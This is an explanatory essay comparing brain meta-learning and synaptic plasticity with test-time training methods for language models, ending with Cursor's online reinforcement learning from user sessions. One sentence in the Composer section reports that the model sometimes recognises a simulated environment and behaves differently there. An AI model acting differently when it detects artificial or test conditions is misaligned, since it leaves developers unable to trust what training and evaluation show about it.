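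### A prefrontal network that learns through its activity

A model can learn from its context only because months of gradient descent gave it weights that make this possible. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the brain similarly has a slow and a fast level of learning. The prefrontal cortex helps with planning and choosing.

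Their theory treats the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it as a recurrent network, meaning that its activity at each moment depends partly on its activity a moment earlier. Over many experiences, the dopamine signal adjusts the network's synapses. If those experiences differ in detail but share a structure, the synapses come to support a second learning procedure that runs entirely in the network's activity. Psychologists use the term meta-learning for this kind of learning to learn.

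Wang and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a simulated gambling task. The network repeatedly chose between two options whose unknown payout probabilities changed in every episode. At each step, it received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, the researchers fixed the weights and gave the network new pairs of options. With each pair, it tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the problem. It could still learn from rewards because they were part of its input, much as a user's correction is part of a language model's context.

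Fast learning can also follow different rules from the slow learning that produced it. In a version of the task where the odds were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile, the fixed-weight network relied more on recent results during the volatile periods, as people do. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

The team also simulated a classic experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. In the 1940s Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. He presented each pair six times, varying the objects' positions, and then switched to a new pair. After many pairs, a monkey would guess on the first trial with a new pair and choose correctly from the second trial on. The simulated network did much the same with pictures it had never seen, although its weights were frozen. The simulation shows that the proposed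 arrangement would work, but not that a brain uses it.

### Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2023 neuroscientists tested the theory's main prediction in mice. If slow synaptic change produces a network that can then learn quickly without further synaptic change, blocking plasticity should hinder novice mice but not expert ones.

Mice with their heads held still licked a left or right spout to get water. On each trial, one spout had, for example, a 60 percent chance of being refilled and the other a 10 percent chance. The odds changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal, so to do well a mouse had to work out from recent results which side was now better. The mice improved at this over several weeks, so they were learning within each session and becoming better learners from one session to the next.

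The team used a virus to make neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eye sockets, produce a light-sensitive inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that helps trigger long-term potentiation. Under blue light, the inhibitor prevents new synaptic strengthening but leaves earlier strengthening in place. In brain slices exposed to the light, dendritic spines did not enlarge as they normally would, but the neurons still fired normally.

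Five mice with the inhibitor received three seconds of light after every choice for 30 sessions. Five control mice without the inhibitor also received the light. During the first five days, both groups based their choices on past rewards to about the same extent. After that, the treated mice relied on past rewards less than the controls did, and the difference remained in the last ten days. Another five mice with the inhibitor first became experts without any light. The experimenters then turned on the light in every other session and detected no change in how these mice chose or how well they performed.

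The expert mice still needed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. In a separate group, the team silenced the region before about 13 percent of choices. On those trials, the mice largely stopped using their recent rewards and fell back on their individual preference for one side. Recordings also showed that activity in the region represented the current value of each side until the next choice.

This is strong support for the slow half of the theory and reasonable support for the fast half. The expert result comes from five mice, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none. The light blocked one type of plasticity in one region, so synapses elsewhere could still have been changing, and short-lived changes that do not depend on CaMKII could still have occurred. The silencing experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the mice largely went back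 to using their reward history on the next trials. If the region's ongoing activity had been the only record of past rewards, silencing it should have erased that record. Something else, perhaps other brain areas, must have preserved it.

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues recorded from a neighbouring prefrontal area in rats that were learning how food sites were depleted and refilled. As the rats learned the rule, the area's activity patterns changed systematically, and so did the way the network updated each site's value after a reward. Wang and colleagues' theory would predict these changes, although the recordings do not show which synapses changed.

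### Fast changes in movement

Brains also adapt their movements very quickly. When an experimenter applies a 30-degree rotation to the cursor that shows a monkey its hand position, the monkey's first reaches curve away from the target, but within tens of trials they are nearly straight again.

*A Neural Population Mechanism for Rapid Learning* (2018) proposes how animals can adapt their movements quickly without rewiring the motor cortex. Researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons in monkeys' premotor cortex, which prepares movements, and primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles. They fitted models that predicted activity in the second area from activity in the first. The relationship between the areas held throughout adaptation, but premotor activity changed in the "null subspace", the combinations of activity that cancel out before they affect the primary motor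 cortex. For instance, if one premotor neuron excites a target as much as another inhibits it, both can fire more without changing the target's net input. The premotor cortex could use such patterns to prepare a different movement through its existing connections. In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) similarly found that activity during preparation changed in step with behaviour as monkeys learned to reach against an artificial force.

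Stable relationships between neurons don't rule out changes in their synapses. In later simulations, an artificial network with a premotor and a motor module learned the 30-degree rotation with average weight changes of only 1 to 2 percent inside these modules. The statistical relationships between its units hardly changed, and recordings like those from the monkeys could easily miss such small changes in weights. The simulations matched the recordings somewhat better when the learning took place upstream of both areas, but the upstream regions could include the cerebellum, where synapses may well be changing. The motor experiments therefore suggest that a region can take part in fast learning while its own wiring stays nearly the same, but they don't show that the whole brain learned without plasticity.

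Brain–computer interface experiments show more clearly what existing wiring allows. In one experiment, monkeys moved a cursor through a decoder that translated the activity of neurons in their motor cortex into movement. When the experimenters changed the decoder in a way that still suited the neurons' usual patterns of joint activity, the monkeys mastered it within minutes. When the new decoder required different patterns, they could not learn it in a session, and a later training programme took just over nine days on average. Fast learning seems to rearrange patterns the network can already produce.

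### Working memory and short-lived synaptic change

Working memory holds information, such as a phone number between reading and dialling, for a few seconds while a person uses it. Since the 1970s, the main explanation has been that neurons representing the item keep firing, so the memory is held in activity alone. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* still describes this as the dominant model.

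The rival proposal is that synapses hold the item through facilitation, the brief strengthening that follows a spike. The neurons can then stop firing, and a later signal to all of them will produce the strongest response in those with strengthened synapses. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* presents a simulation based on this mechanism, motivated by findings that neurons can fire intermittently or not at all during the delay.

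Some evidence from people fits the synaptic proposal. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* reports an experiment in which people tried to remember the position of a briefly shown square over a delay. Even when they had seen the square, the related brain activity came and went during the delay. When they had not consciously seen it, the researchers found no such activity after about one second, although people could still guess the position better than chance. In other experiments, an irrelevant stimulus or a magnetic pulse to the brain during the delay made a remembered item detectable again in brain recordings, as expected if the item had been stored without continuous activity.

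*Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* sets out the case for persistent firing. Errors are more likely on trials with weaker firing during the delay, and firing also tracks performance as a judgement gets harder. This is hard to explain if firing is only a by-product. The two accounts are compatible, and a brain could well use firing for an item it is attending to and synapses for one it has set aside.

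If synapses do contribute, even briefly remembering a phone number involves changing connection strengths, and the brain has no clear division like the one between a language model's weights and its state. Some artificial networks use fast weights, which are designed to change temporarily in a similar way.

### Does adaptive behaviour need plasticity at all?

Several researchers have gone further and argued that a well-trained brain might adapt with no synaptic change. *Computation or Weight Adaptation?* points out that language models with fixed weights can pick up the regularities in a stream of arbitrary words within a prompt, which psychologists usually assume requires plasticity. In *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses*, Capone and Falorsi (2024) argue that people and animals can change their behaviour too quickly for synaptic change to be responsible. They built recurrent networks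 in which the activity of one group of neurons acts as "virtual weights" for another, so the network can follow a learning rule while its real connections stay fixed.

A fast change in behaviour does not rule out a synaptic cause, since one plateau potential can give a place cell in the hippocampus a new place field within seconds. Capone and Falorsi have a stronger argument for adaptation without synaptic change, based on information rather than speed. A circuit can combine signals from many places, whereas a synapse has access mainly to signals at its own location. In their simulation of a task with changing rules, the virtual weights switched to the correct rule after one error, while a local synaptic rule stayed at chance however fast it ran. But they tested only one kind of local rule, and real synapses also respond to signals such as dopamine that reach large areas.

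The expert mice and the fixed-weight networks support the more limited claim that a system can adapt to a new case of a familiar kind of problem without lasting changes to its synapses or weights at that moment. These systems had all learned through such changes beforehand, whereas the mice whose plasticity was blocked had not finished that learning. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues trained the output weights of recurrent networks for 30,000 to 50,000 units of simulated time. With all the weights fixed, the networks could then learn to imitate a new signal in 50 to 200 units. After training on waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20, they could learn other periods in that range and slightly outside it.

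The strongest evidence against the broader claim is that long-term memories survive periods when a brain's neurons are silent. The brain therefore cannot keep every skill and fact through ongoing activity alone. The networks of Klos and colleagues kept producing a newly learned signal after the teacher was removed, but only because the researchers supplied a constant context signal that identified the task. Without it, the network would have had no record of which signal it had learned, because its weights had not changed. Similarly, a language model that is shut down and restarted keeps everything that training put into its weights, but it loses whatever it worked out during a conversation unless someone has saved the text or the cache.

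## Updating weights while the model reads

An ordinary transformer responds to a prompt as if the prompt had slightly changed its weights, although the hardware never computes that change. Some experimental models do change their weights while reading, a method called test-time training. As such a model reads a long document, it trains on the text it has already read and processes the rest with the updated weights. The system nearly always discards the new weights when the document ends.

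The main reason to update weights while the model reads is to reduce computation. With full attention, each token takes more work than the last. If the model instead stores what it has read in a fixed number of weights, the millionth token takes no more work than the thousandth. But a fixed number of weights can't hold every detail of an ever longer text.

### Fast weights and the delta rule

The idea of giving a network some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly dates from the 1980s. The simplest fast-weight memory is a matrix S that stores pairs of vectors, a key and a value, like those in an attention layer. To look something up, the network multiplies S by a key. To store a value v under a key k, it applies the delta rule:

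$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

The memory S currently returns Sk for the key k, so the error is v − Sk, where v is the value it should return. Multiplying the error by the transpose of the key gives a matrix, and the network adds a fraction β of that matrix to S. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the next lookup with k returns exactly v.

Suppose that β is 1 and S starts as all zeros. The first item to store is v = (2, 1) under k = (1, 0). The empty memory returns (0, 0), so the error is (2, 1), and the write gives

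$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second item is v = (0, 1) under k = (0.6, 0.8). This key partly overlaps with the first, so the memory already returns (1.2, 0.6) for it. The error is (−1.2, 0.4), and after the write

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 & -0.96 \\ 1.24 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}$$

A lookup with the second key now returns the correct value, (0, 1), but one with the first key returns (1.28, 1.24) instead of (2, 1). Storing the second item damaged the memory of the first because their keys were similar.

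If the second key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the first, the matrix would have stored both items intact. But a matrix with two columns has room for only two keys at right angles to each other, and one with a thousand columns has room for only a thousand. A long text has far more tokens than that, so some writes will inevitably alter what earlier ones stored.

Linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation, leaves out the correction and adds vkᵀ for each pair. In the example, it would return (2, 1.6) for the first key and (1.2, 1.6) for the second, both of which are wrong. But its sums can be computed in any order, which suits parallel hardware, whereas each delta-rule write depends on the result of the earlier ones.

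The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. The loss ½‖Sk − v‖² has the gradient (Sk − v)kᵀ with respect to S, and subtracting β times that gradient from S gives the rule. A network that uses the rule is therefore training a tiny model, the matrix S, to predict values from keys. Other methods train a larger model in the same way, or train the model to predict something more useful.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces several current designs to a 1992 paper on fast weights by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One is DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule. Another, Gated DeltaNet, adds a way to forget. Both are simple forms of fast weights, and Moonshot AI has tested the second at large scale in a model called Kimi Linear.

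Whether S counts as weights or state is partly a matter of naming, since the network rewrites S constantly and starts each new text with a fresh one. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) groups fast weights and this kind of state together as test-time memory, and contrasts both with the slow weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use.

### Training on the text as it arrives

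Dynamic evaluation, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues pioneered, is an older way to update a language model during use. The model continues its pre-training on whatever it is reading, without human labels. By the end of a long novel, it should have become better at predicting that novel.

Tandon and colleagues show that updating weights during reading often helps less than one might hope because the starting weights were not trained for it. They removed the attention layers from a small transformer, so it could predict each token only from the one before. Then they let it take a gradient step after every token, so it could retain earlier text only in its weights. The updates barely improved its predictions when it began with ordinary weights. When they trained the starting weights to be updated this way, it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention, at least on texts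 of 128 tokens.

Ordinary training finds weights that predict well without further updates, but the best weights to start learning from can be quite different. For example, a model might have a single weight w and read two kinds of document, with a loss of (w − 1)² on the first and 0.1(w + 1)² on the second. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives w ≈ 0.82. Now suppose the model takes one gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.5, on whichever document it reads. On the first kind, this step reaches the ideal value of 1 from any starting point. On the second kind, the loss is much flatter, so the step covers only a tenth of the distance to the ideal value of −1. The best starting point is therefore −1. The model's loss on the first kind is 4 before learning, but after one step its loss is zero on either kind. Starting from 0.82 would have left a loss of about 0.27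 on the second.

Their method, TTT-E2E, applies this idea to a language model. In use, it works as follows:

1. The model reads a batch of about a thousand tokens (1K) and predicts each one from the text before it. Its attention layers look back over a sliding window of 8K tokens.
2. It compares the predictions with the actual tokens and averages the losses.
3. It takes one gradient step, which changes only feedforward layers in the last quarter of its blocks.
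4. It reads the next batch with the new weights.

For a context of 128K tokens, that makes 128 learning steps. If Bᵢ is the i-th batch, b the number of tokens in it and ℓₜ the loss on token t, each step is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t \in B_i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

This is the inner loop. The outer loop takes place beforehand, during training, and finds the starting weights W₀. It runs the whole inner loop on each training text, which has T tokens, and averages the losses along the way:

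$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\,\sum_{t \in B_i}\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

It then adjusts W₀ to lower that average. Since every Wᵢ depends on W₀ through earlier gradient steps, the outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients. This is meta-learning, as in the theory of the prefrontal cortex, except that here the fast learner changes its weights.

Learning from one token at a time is slow, because each step has to wait for the previous one, and a single unusual token can produce a huge gradient. Larger batches avoid both problems but made the predictions worse in the team's tests. The weights also don't yet store anything from the batch the model is still reading, but the attention window is longer than a batch, so the model can still use those tokens through attention.

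Updating the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable, so the team left them fixed. The number of updated feedforward layers mattered because these layers hold everything the model keeps from beyond the window. In a 24-layer model, updating six was enough to benefit from longer contexts as full attention does. Updating only one or three was not enough, and updating twelve was hardly better than six. Each block that learns also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed during use, as a simple protection against forgetting. The team made the feedforward layers narrower throughout the model so that this addition didn't increase the total number of weights.

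When the model writes, it takes a learning step each time its output fills a batch, so it trains on text it has just generated, which may be risky. In a small test, the team gave models 8K tokens from books, let them write another 8K, and used a separate model, Qwen-3-8B, to score how predictable the result was. TTT-E2E scored better than full attention, and about twenty samples that the team read looked reasonable. But these were base models with no training to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the test doesn't show how an assistant would change while learning from its own answers.

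### Better prediction, poor recall

The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. At 128K tokens of context, its loss was lower than that of a comparable transformer with full attention, and it processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast. Its advantage in loss was the same at every context length tested, whereas Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs with a fixed-size memory, did worse relative to the transformer as the context grew.

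TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention, however, came mostly from the early part of each text, and it was present even in the first thousand tokens, before any learning step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that their model's weights only have to suit the present batch, because later updates will adapt them to the rest, whereas fixed weights have to suit every possible future text. That seems plausible, and it means that the lower average loss does not directly measure how much the model stored. The better evidence for storage is that TTT-E2E kept up with full attention to the end of the context, although its own attention reached back only 8K tokens.

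TTT-E2E did much worse when it had to recall something exactly. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, researchers hide an irrelevant item in a long text and ask the model for it. At 128K tokens, a model with full attention found a hidden passkey 99 percent of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6 percent of the time. For a hidden number the scores were 86 and 5 percent, and for a long random identifier 64 and 3 percent. The same architecture without learning during use did about as well as TTT-E2E. An 8K window covers about 6 percent of a 128K text, so TTT-E2E probably found the item only when it lay within the window.

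This is an expected weakness of a compressed memory. A random passkey doesn't help predict the surrounding text, so the learning steps are unlikely to preserve it. Tandon and colleagues compare this to how people remember the gist of a lecture but forget the lecturer's first word. An assistant that has to quote clause 14 of a contract needs more exact recall.

Training can also be slow. On texts of 8K tokens, the length used for most pre-training, TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention, though at 128K it trained 1.2 times as fast as full attention. Part of the slowdown arises because the standard fast software for attention doesn't support gradients of gradients. The team proposed writing new software, or starting from an ordinary pre-trained transformer and adding the outer loop only near the end of training, but had not yet tried either.

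### Titans and the size of a surprise

TTT-E2E has one learning task for the whole network, predicting the next token. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) instead gives the model a separate memory module with its own task. The module is a small feedforward network M that learns to produce a value vₜ from a key kₜ, as the matrix in the delta-rule example does. Its loss is ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖², whose gradient measures how surprising a token is. A pair that the memory already predicts well produces a small gradient, so it changes the memory much less than an unexpected pair does.

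The full update has two more parts:

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad u_t = \eta_t\,u_{t-1} - \theta_t\,\nabla\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Mₜ is the module's weights after token xₜ, and uₜ is the change to them. The learning rate θₜ sets how strongly the current surprise affects the update. The momentum term ηₜuₜ₋₁ carries over part of the previous change, so a surprising token keeps affecting the memory for a while. The decay αₜ shrinks everything already stored, from no change at 0 to complete erasure at 1. The network calculates θₜ, ηₜ and αₜ from the current token, so it can learn in training when to keep information and when to discard it. Without momentum and decay, and with a single matrix for M, this is the delta rule again.

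The paper argues that the momentum term has a human parallel, because people often remember what came just after a shock. The equation fits that description only loosely, since momentum repeats the direction of earlier weight changes and does not store the newer tokens. Removing momentum still lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7 to 87.1 percent, while removing decay lowered it to 85.6 and replacing the small network with a single matrix lowered it to 85.3.

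In the version that did best on long texts, the model reads one segment at a time. Before each segment, it looks up related material in the memory and places it in front of the new text, where ordinary attention can use it. Then it updates the memory. In three tests, this version found a hidden item in 16K tokens at least 95 percent of the time, while DeltaNet found it 71, 5 and 0 percent of the time. This is far better than TTT-E2E's result, but the texts were an eighth as long, and the comparison did not include a transformer with full attention.

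The Titans models were tiny by current standards, with 170 million to 760 million weights and 15 or 30 billion tokens of training data. One fine-tuned version beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through very long texts, but GPT-4 had not been fine-tuned for the test.

*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports an attempt to rebuild the system and test it on language, product recommendation and forecasting. The memory recovered information that the model would otherwise have lost by reading in segments. But when the rest of the network was frozen, updating the memory did not produce meaningful learning during use. The rest of the network apparently has to learn to work with a changing memory, much as TTT-E2E needs specially trained starting weights.

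### Hope and memories of different speeds

*Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, fills the gap between a transformer's ever-changing attention and its fixed feedforward weights. In their architecture, called Hope, a chain of feedforward blocks changes at several speeds. If block ℓ has a period of C tokens, it keeps its weights fixed for C tokens, adds up the gradients it would have followed, and then changes once:

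$$\theta^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \theta^{(\ell)} - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta^{(\ell)}; x_t)$$

One block might change every 500 tokens, for example, and another every 8,000. The fast block adapts quickly but also loses information quickly. Ideally, a slower block retains that information for longer, and the fast block can recover it because training links the blocks' starting weights. The two-variable model of synaptic consolidation similarly links a fast variable to a slow one.

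Hope puts these blocks after a modified Titans memory. In the original Titans, fixed weights turn each token into a key and a value. In Hope, the parts that produce the keys, values and learning rate also change as the model reads, so the model can adjust how it learns as well as what it has stored. A simpler variant, Hope-Attention, keeps ordinary attention and replaces only the feedforward layers.

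The team trained Hope from scratch with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger model averaged 58.0 percent on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a transformer of the same size. It also solved a kind of problem on which transformers are known to be weak. When the task was to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, Hope scored 100 percent on both test sets and the transformer 46 and 0 percent. (An LSTM, a much older recurrent design, scored 100 percent too.)

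Exact recall was again the weak point. Hope found a long identifier hidden in 16K tokens 25 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the transformer and 42 percent for Hope-Attention. After fine-tuning, Hope did well on BABILong with texts of up to 10 million tokens, but the team warns that all the small models it tested can do much worse without fine-tuning.

The result closest to everyday learning involved Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the model barely knew. The team converted Llama 3 models with 3 or 8 billion weights and continued their training on 15 billion tokens. The models then studied material in one language followed by the other, and translated phrases from both into English. An unconverted Llama model with the same extra training did well when it studied only one language, but far worse when it studied both in sequence. Each added memory level, updating at its own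 speed, reduced the damage, and a version with three extra levels nearly matched the unconverted model's single-language scores. This is good evidence that several speeds can reduce interference within one long session, but the experiment doesn't show how much a model would retain after studying a hundred languages.

### Adding fast weights to existing models

Training a new architecture from scratch is a large risk for a company that already has a good transformer. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid this by reusing weights that every transformer already has. A feedforward layer ends with a matrix that converts its internal activity into the layer's output. In selected layers, the method treats this matrix as fast weights and rewrites it after each chunk of text:

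$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\hat{V}^{\top} Z$$

Z holds the keys, which are the layer's internal activity for each token in the chunk. V̂ holds the values to store, which the model computes from nearby tokens, including the next one. The team, mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, argues that including the next token is essential. Suppose "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, and "Ada" now appears again. If the layer had stored only the current token under each key, it would recall "Ada", which doesn't help predict what comes next, whereas storing the next token would let it recall "Lovelace". An induction head does something similar with attention alone.

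There is no error correction in this update. It simply adds, like linear attention, which lets the hardware process many chunks in parallel.

A model needs further training before the method works. Feng and colleagues trained a modified 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 35 billion more tokens, and trained an unmodified copy the same way for comparison. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the modified model scored 78.7 percent at 64K tokens and 77.0 at 128K, compared with 74.3 and 74.8 for the copy. At 4K it scored half a point lower than the copy. The gains at 64K were 2.1 points for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 2.7 for a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The latter gain shrank to 1.2 points when the modified and unmodified models both used a standard technique for extending the context.

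A few months later, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) changed what the matrix stores. Its method, TTT-NTP, uses the layer's own hidden state at the next position as the value, so the stored item already reflects the surrounding text. TTT-NTP also restores the error correction. During training the updates are added together, but when a user's prompt arrives, the system reads it once and solves for the single change that best fits up to the last 8,192 tokens, with a penalty on large changes. The system puts the original weights back after the model writes its answer.

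Adding up the writes for the whole prompt without the correction lowered the Llama model's average on RULER from 55.8 percent, its score with no update, to 12.6 percent, because frequent and repetitive keys overwhelmed everything else. This is the disturbance in the two-item example on a much larger scale. With the correction, the average rose to 59.7 percent. Three other models, with between 0.6 billion and 7 billion weights, gained 3 to 4 points.

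The evidence is weaker on real documents. TTT-NTP raised the Llama model's score on 215 multiple-choice questions from 25.6 to 31.2 percent, a gain of 12 correct answers. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran In-Place TTT under the same conditions as their own method, and it scored below all four original models on average. This does not necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues allowed at most 2 billion tokens of extra training, far less than 35 billion, and that training harmed three of the four models even without fast weights. Compared with models given the extra training but no fast weights, In-Place TTT did better on one and worse on three. It may need much more training before it helps, or the small gains in the original paper may depend on the details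 of the training. An independent test with 35 billion tokens would help settle the question.

Researchers are still working out what a model should write to its fast weights. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes writes to In-Place TTT's matrix selective, depending on the query. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* adds questions about earlier material during post-training, to train the slow weights to store what will be useful later.

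### Practising on one problem

Test-time training has uses beyond long documents. Tandon and colleagues trace one form to the 1970s, when researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each new case, using the past cases most like it. Researchers can also train an image-recognition network on the picture it has to classify, by hiding parts of the picture and having the network fill them in. This helps most with pictures unlike those in the network's original training data.

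AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a more demanding version. For each test problem, it generated a series of easier problems and trained on them by reinforcement learning before returning to the original. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used a similar method on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. Their system trained on altered copies of those examples.

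These are among the clearest successes of learning during use, and they show that it can improve reasoning as well as memory for a text. They suit problems that have a definite answer and justify a lot of computing. A mathematics system can spend a long time practising for one proof, but a chatbot user expects a reply within seconds.

### What remains when the input ends

Most of these methods discard their weight changes by design. In-Place TTT resets its fast weights at the boundary between documents, and TTT-NTP does so after every answer. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge in *Nested Learning* that what a model gains from test-time training "does not persist once the current context is removed", so they class it as a form of in-context learning. That fits what a user would notice, since someone who came back the next day would find the same model as before, whether the earlier session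 had been stored in a key-value cache or in altered weights.

Leaving out the reset would not be enough to turn these methods into continuous weight updating. The outer loop of TTT-E2E prepares the starting weights for up to 128K tokens of one text. After weeks of unrelated conversations, the weights could be far from any state that training covered, and nobody has shown that the model would still learn well. Later updates would keep disturbing what earlier ones had stored, and a provider would have to either store and run separate weights for each user or mix what different users had taught the model.

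But resets are not always best. Tandon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot controller that trained itself on a continuous video of its workstation improved much more without resets. Consecutive moments in a workshop are similar, so what the controller learned earlier stays useful. A person's working life is more like that video than like a set of unrelated documents, which is a reason to want persistent updates despite the difficulties.

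Speed does not prevent a model from updating its weights as it reads. A TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights takes about 9 milliseconds per thousand tokens, including learning, on one Nvidia H100 chip. The fastest well-documented lasting change at a synapse links events seconds apart. But the model loses its changes when the text ends, whereas a change at a synapse can last for days.

The evidence also comes from small models. Hope's largest version trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, TTT-E2E's had 3 billion, and the largest existing model used with In-Place TTT had 14 billion, while leading open models have trillions. Tandon and colleagues expect their method to keep pace with full attention in much larger training runs, but its advantage was still shrinking slightly as the models grew. There is no public sign that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini trains its feedforward layers on a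 user's text while reading it, although their developers publish little about how the models work.

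## Updating weights from use after release

Test-time training usually ends with a reset, so a bad update affects only one document. A persistent update affects every later session, so a system that makes them needs a learning signal, a measurement that distinguishes improvements from damage. Prediction error is enough for a model that only has to predict the rest of a novel, but it is much harder to measure whether an assistant's answer was useful.

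### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on how programmers respond to them. It began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

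Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose the editor should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Cursor could then give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

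$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its reward makes suggestions only above that threshold. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely:

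$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's output, and R is the reward. The term π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces a in state s. The formula averages over outputs from the same weights it updates, so it needs data from the current model, called on-policy data. After an update, the existing data describe an older model. If the new model no longer makes some bad suggestion, the old records still contain penalties for it but nothing about what the model now suggests instead.

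Cursor therefore had to release a new checkpoint and collect responses to it before taking the next step. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. This spares them distraction, but the model seems to have learned mainly when to make a suggestion, not how to write better code.

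### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is Cursor's larger model, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
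2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates an adjustment to all the model's weights.
4. It runs the adjusted model on a set of tests, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the model has not become significantly worse at anything, Cursor releases it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

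Most of Composer's training takes place before this, in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite well, but the programmer much less well. Another problem is that the model sometimes recognises a fake environment and behaves differently, as Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Learning from real sessions avoids both problems.

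Cursor A/B tested the result on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or starting rates. The first two measures are close to what the loop rewards, so their improvement mainly shows that the training worked as intended. It is weaker evidence that the code was better, because a buggy edit can stay in a codebase if nobody notices the bug.

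### Why it takes so many users

A programmer may delete a good edit because the plan changed, so a single response is weak evidence of an edit's quality. Suppose users keep half of all edits, and an update raises that share to 51.14 percent, a relative increase of 2.28 percent. It would take about 15,000 edits from each version for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Averaging over large batches reduces this noise, and Jackson and colleagues report that the loop needs large batches to make progress.

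In simulated training, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user's request produces only one attempt, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides some of Cursor's infrastructure, pointed out in the same interview. A low reward might then mean that the answer was bad or that the request was hard. Failures also do more harm in the product, because a strange answer annoys a customer instead of just wasting a little computing time.

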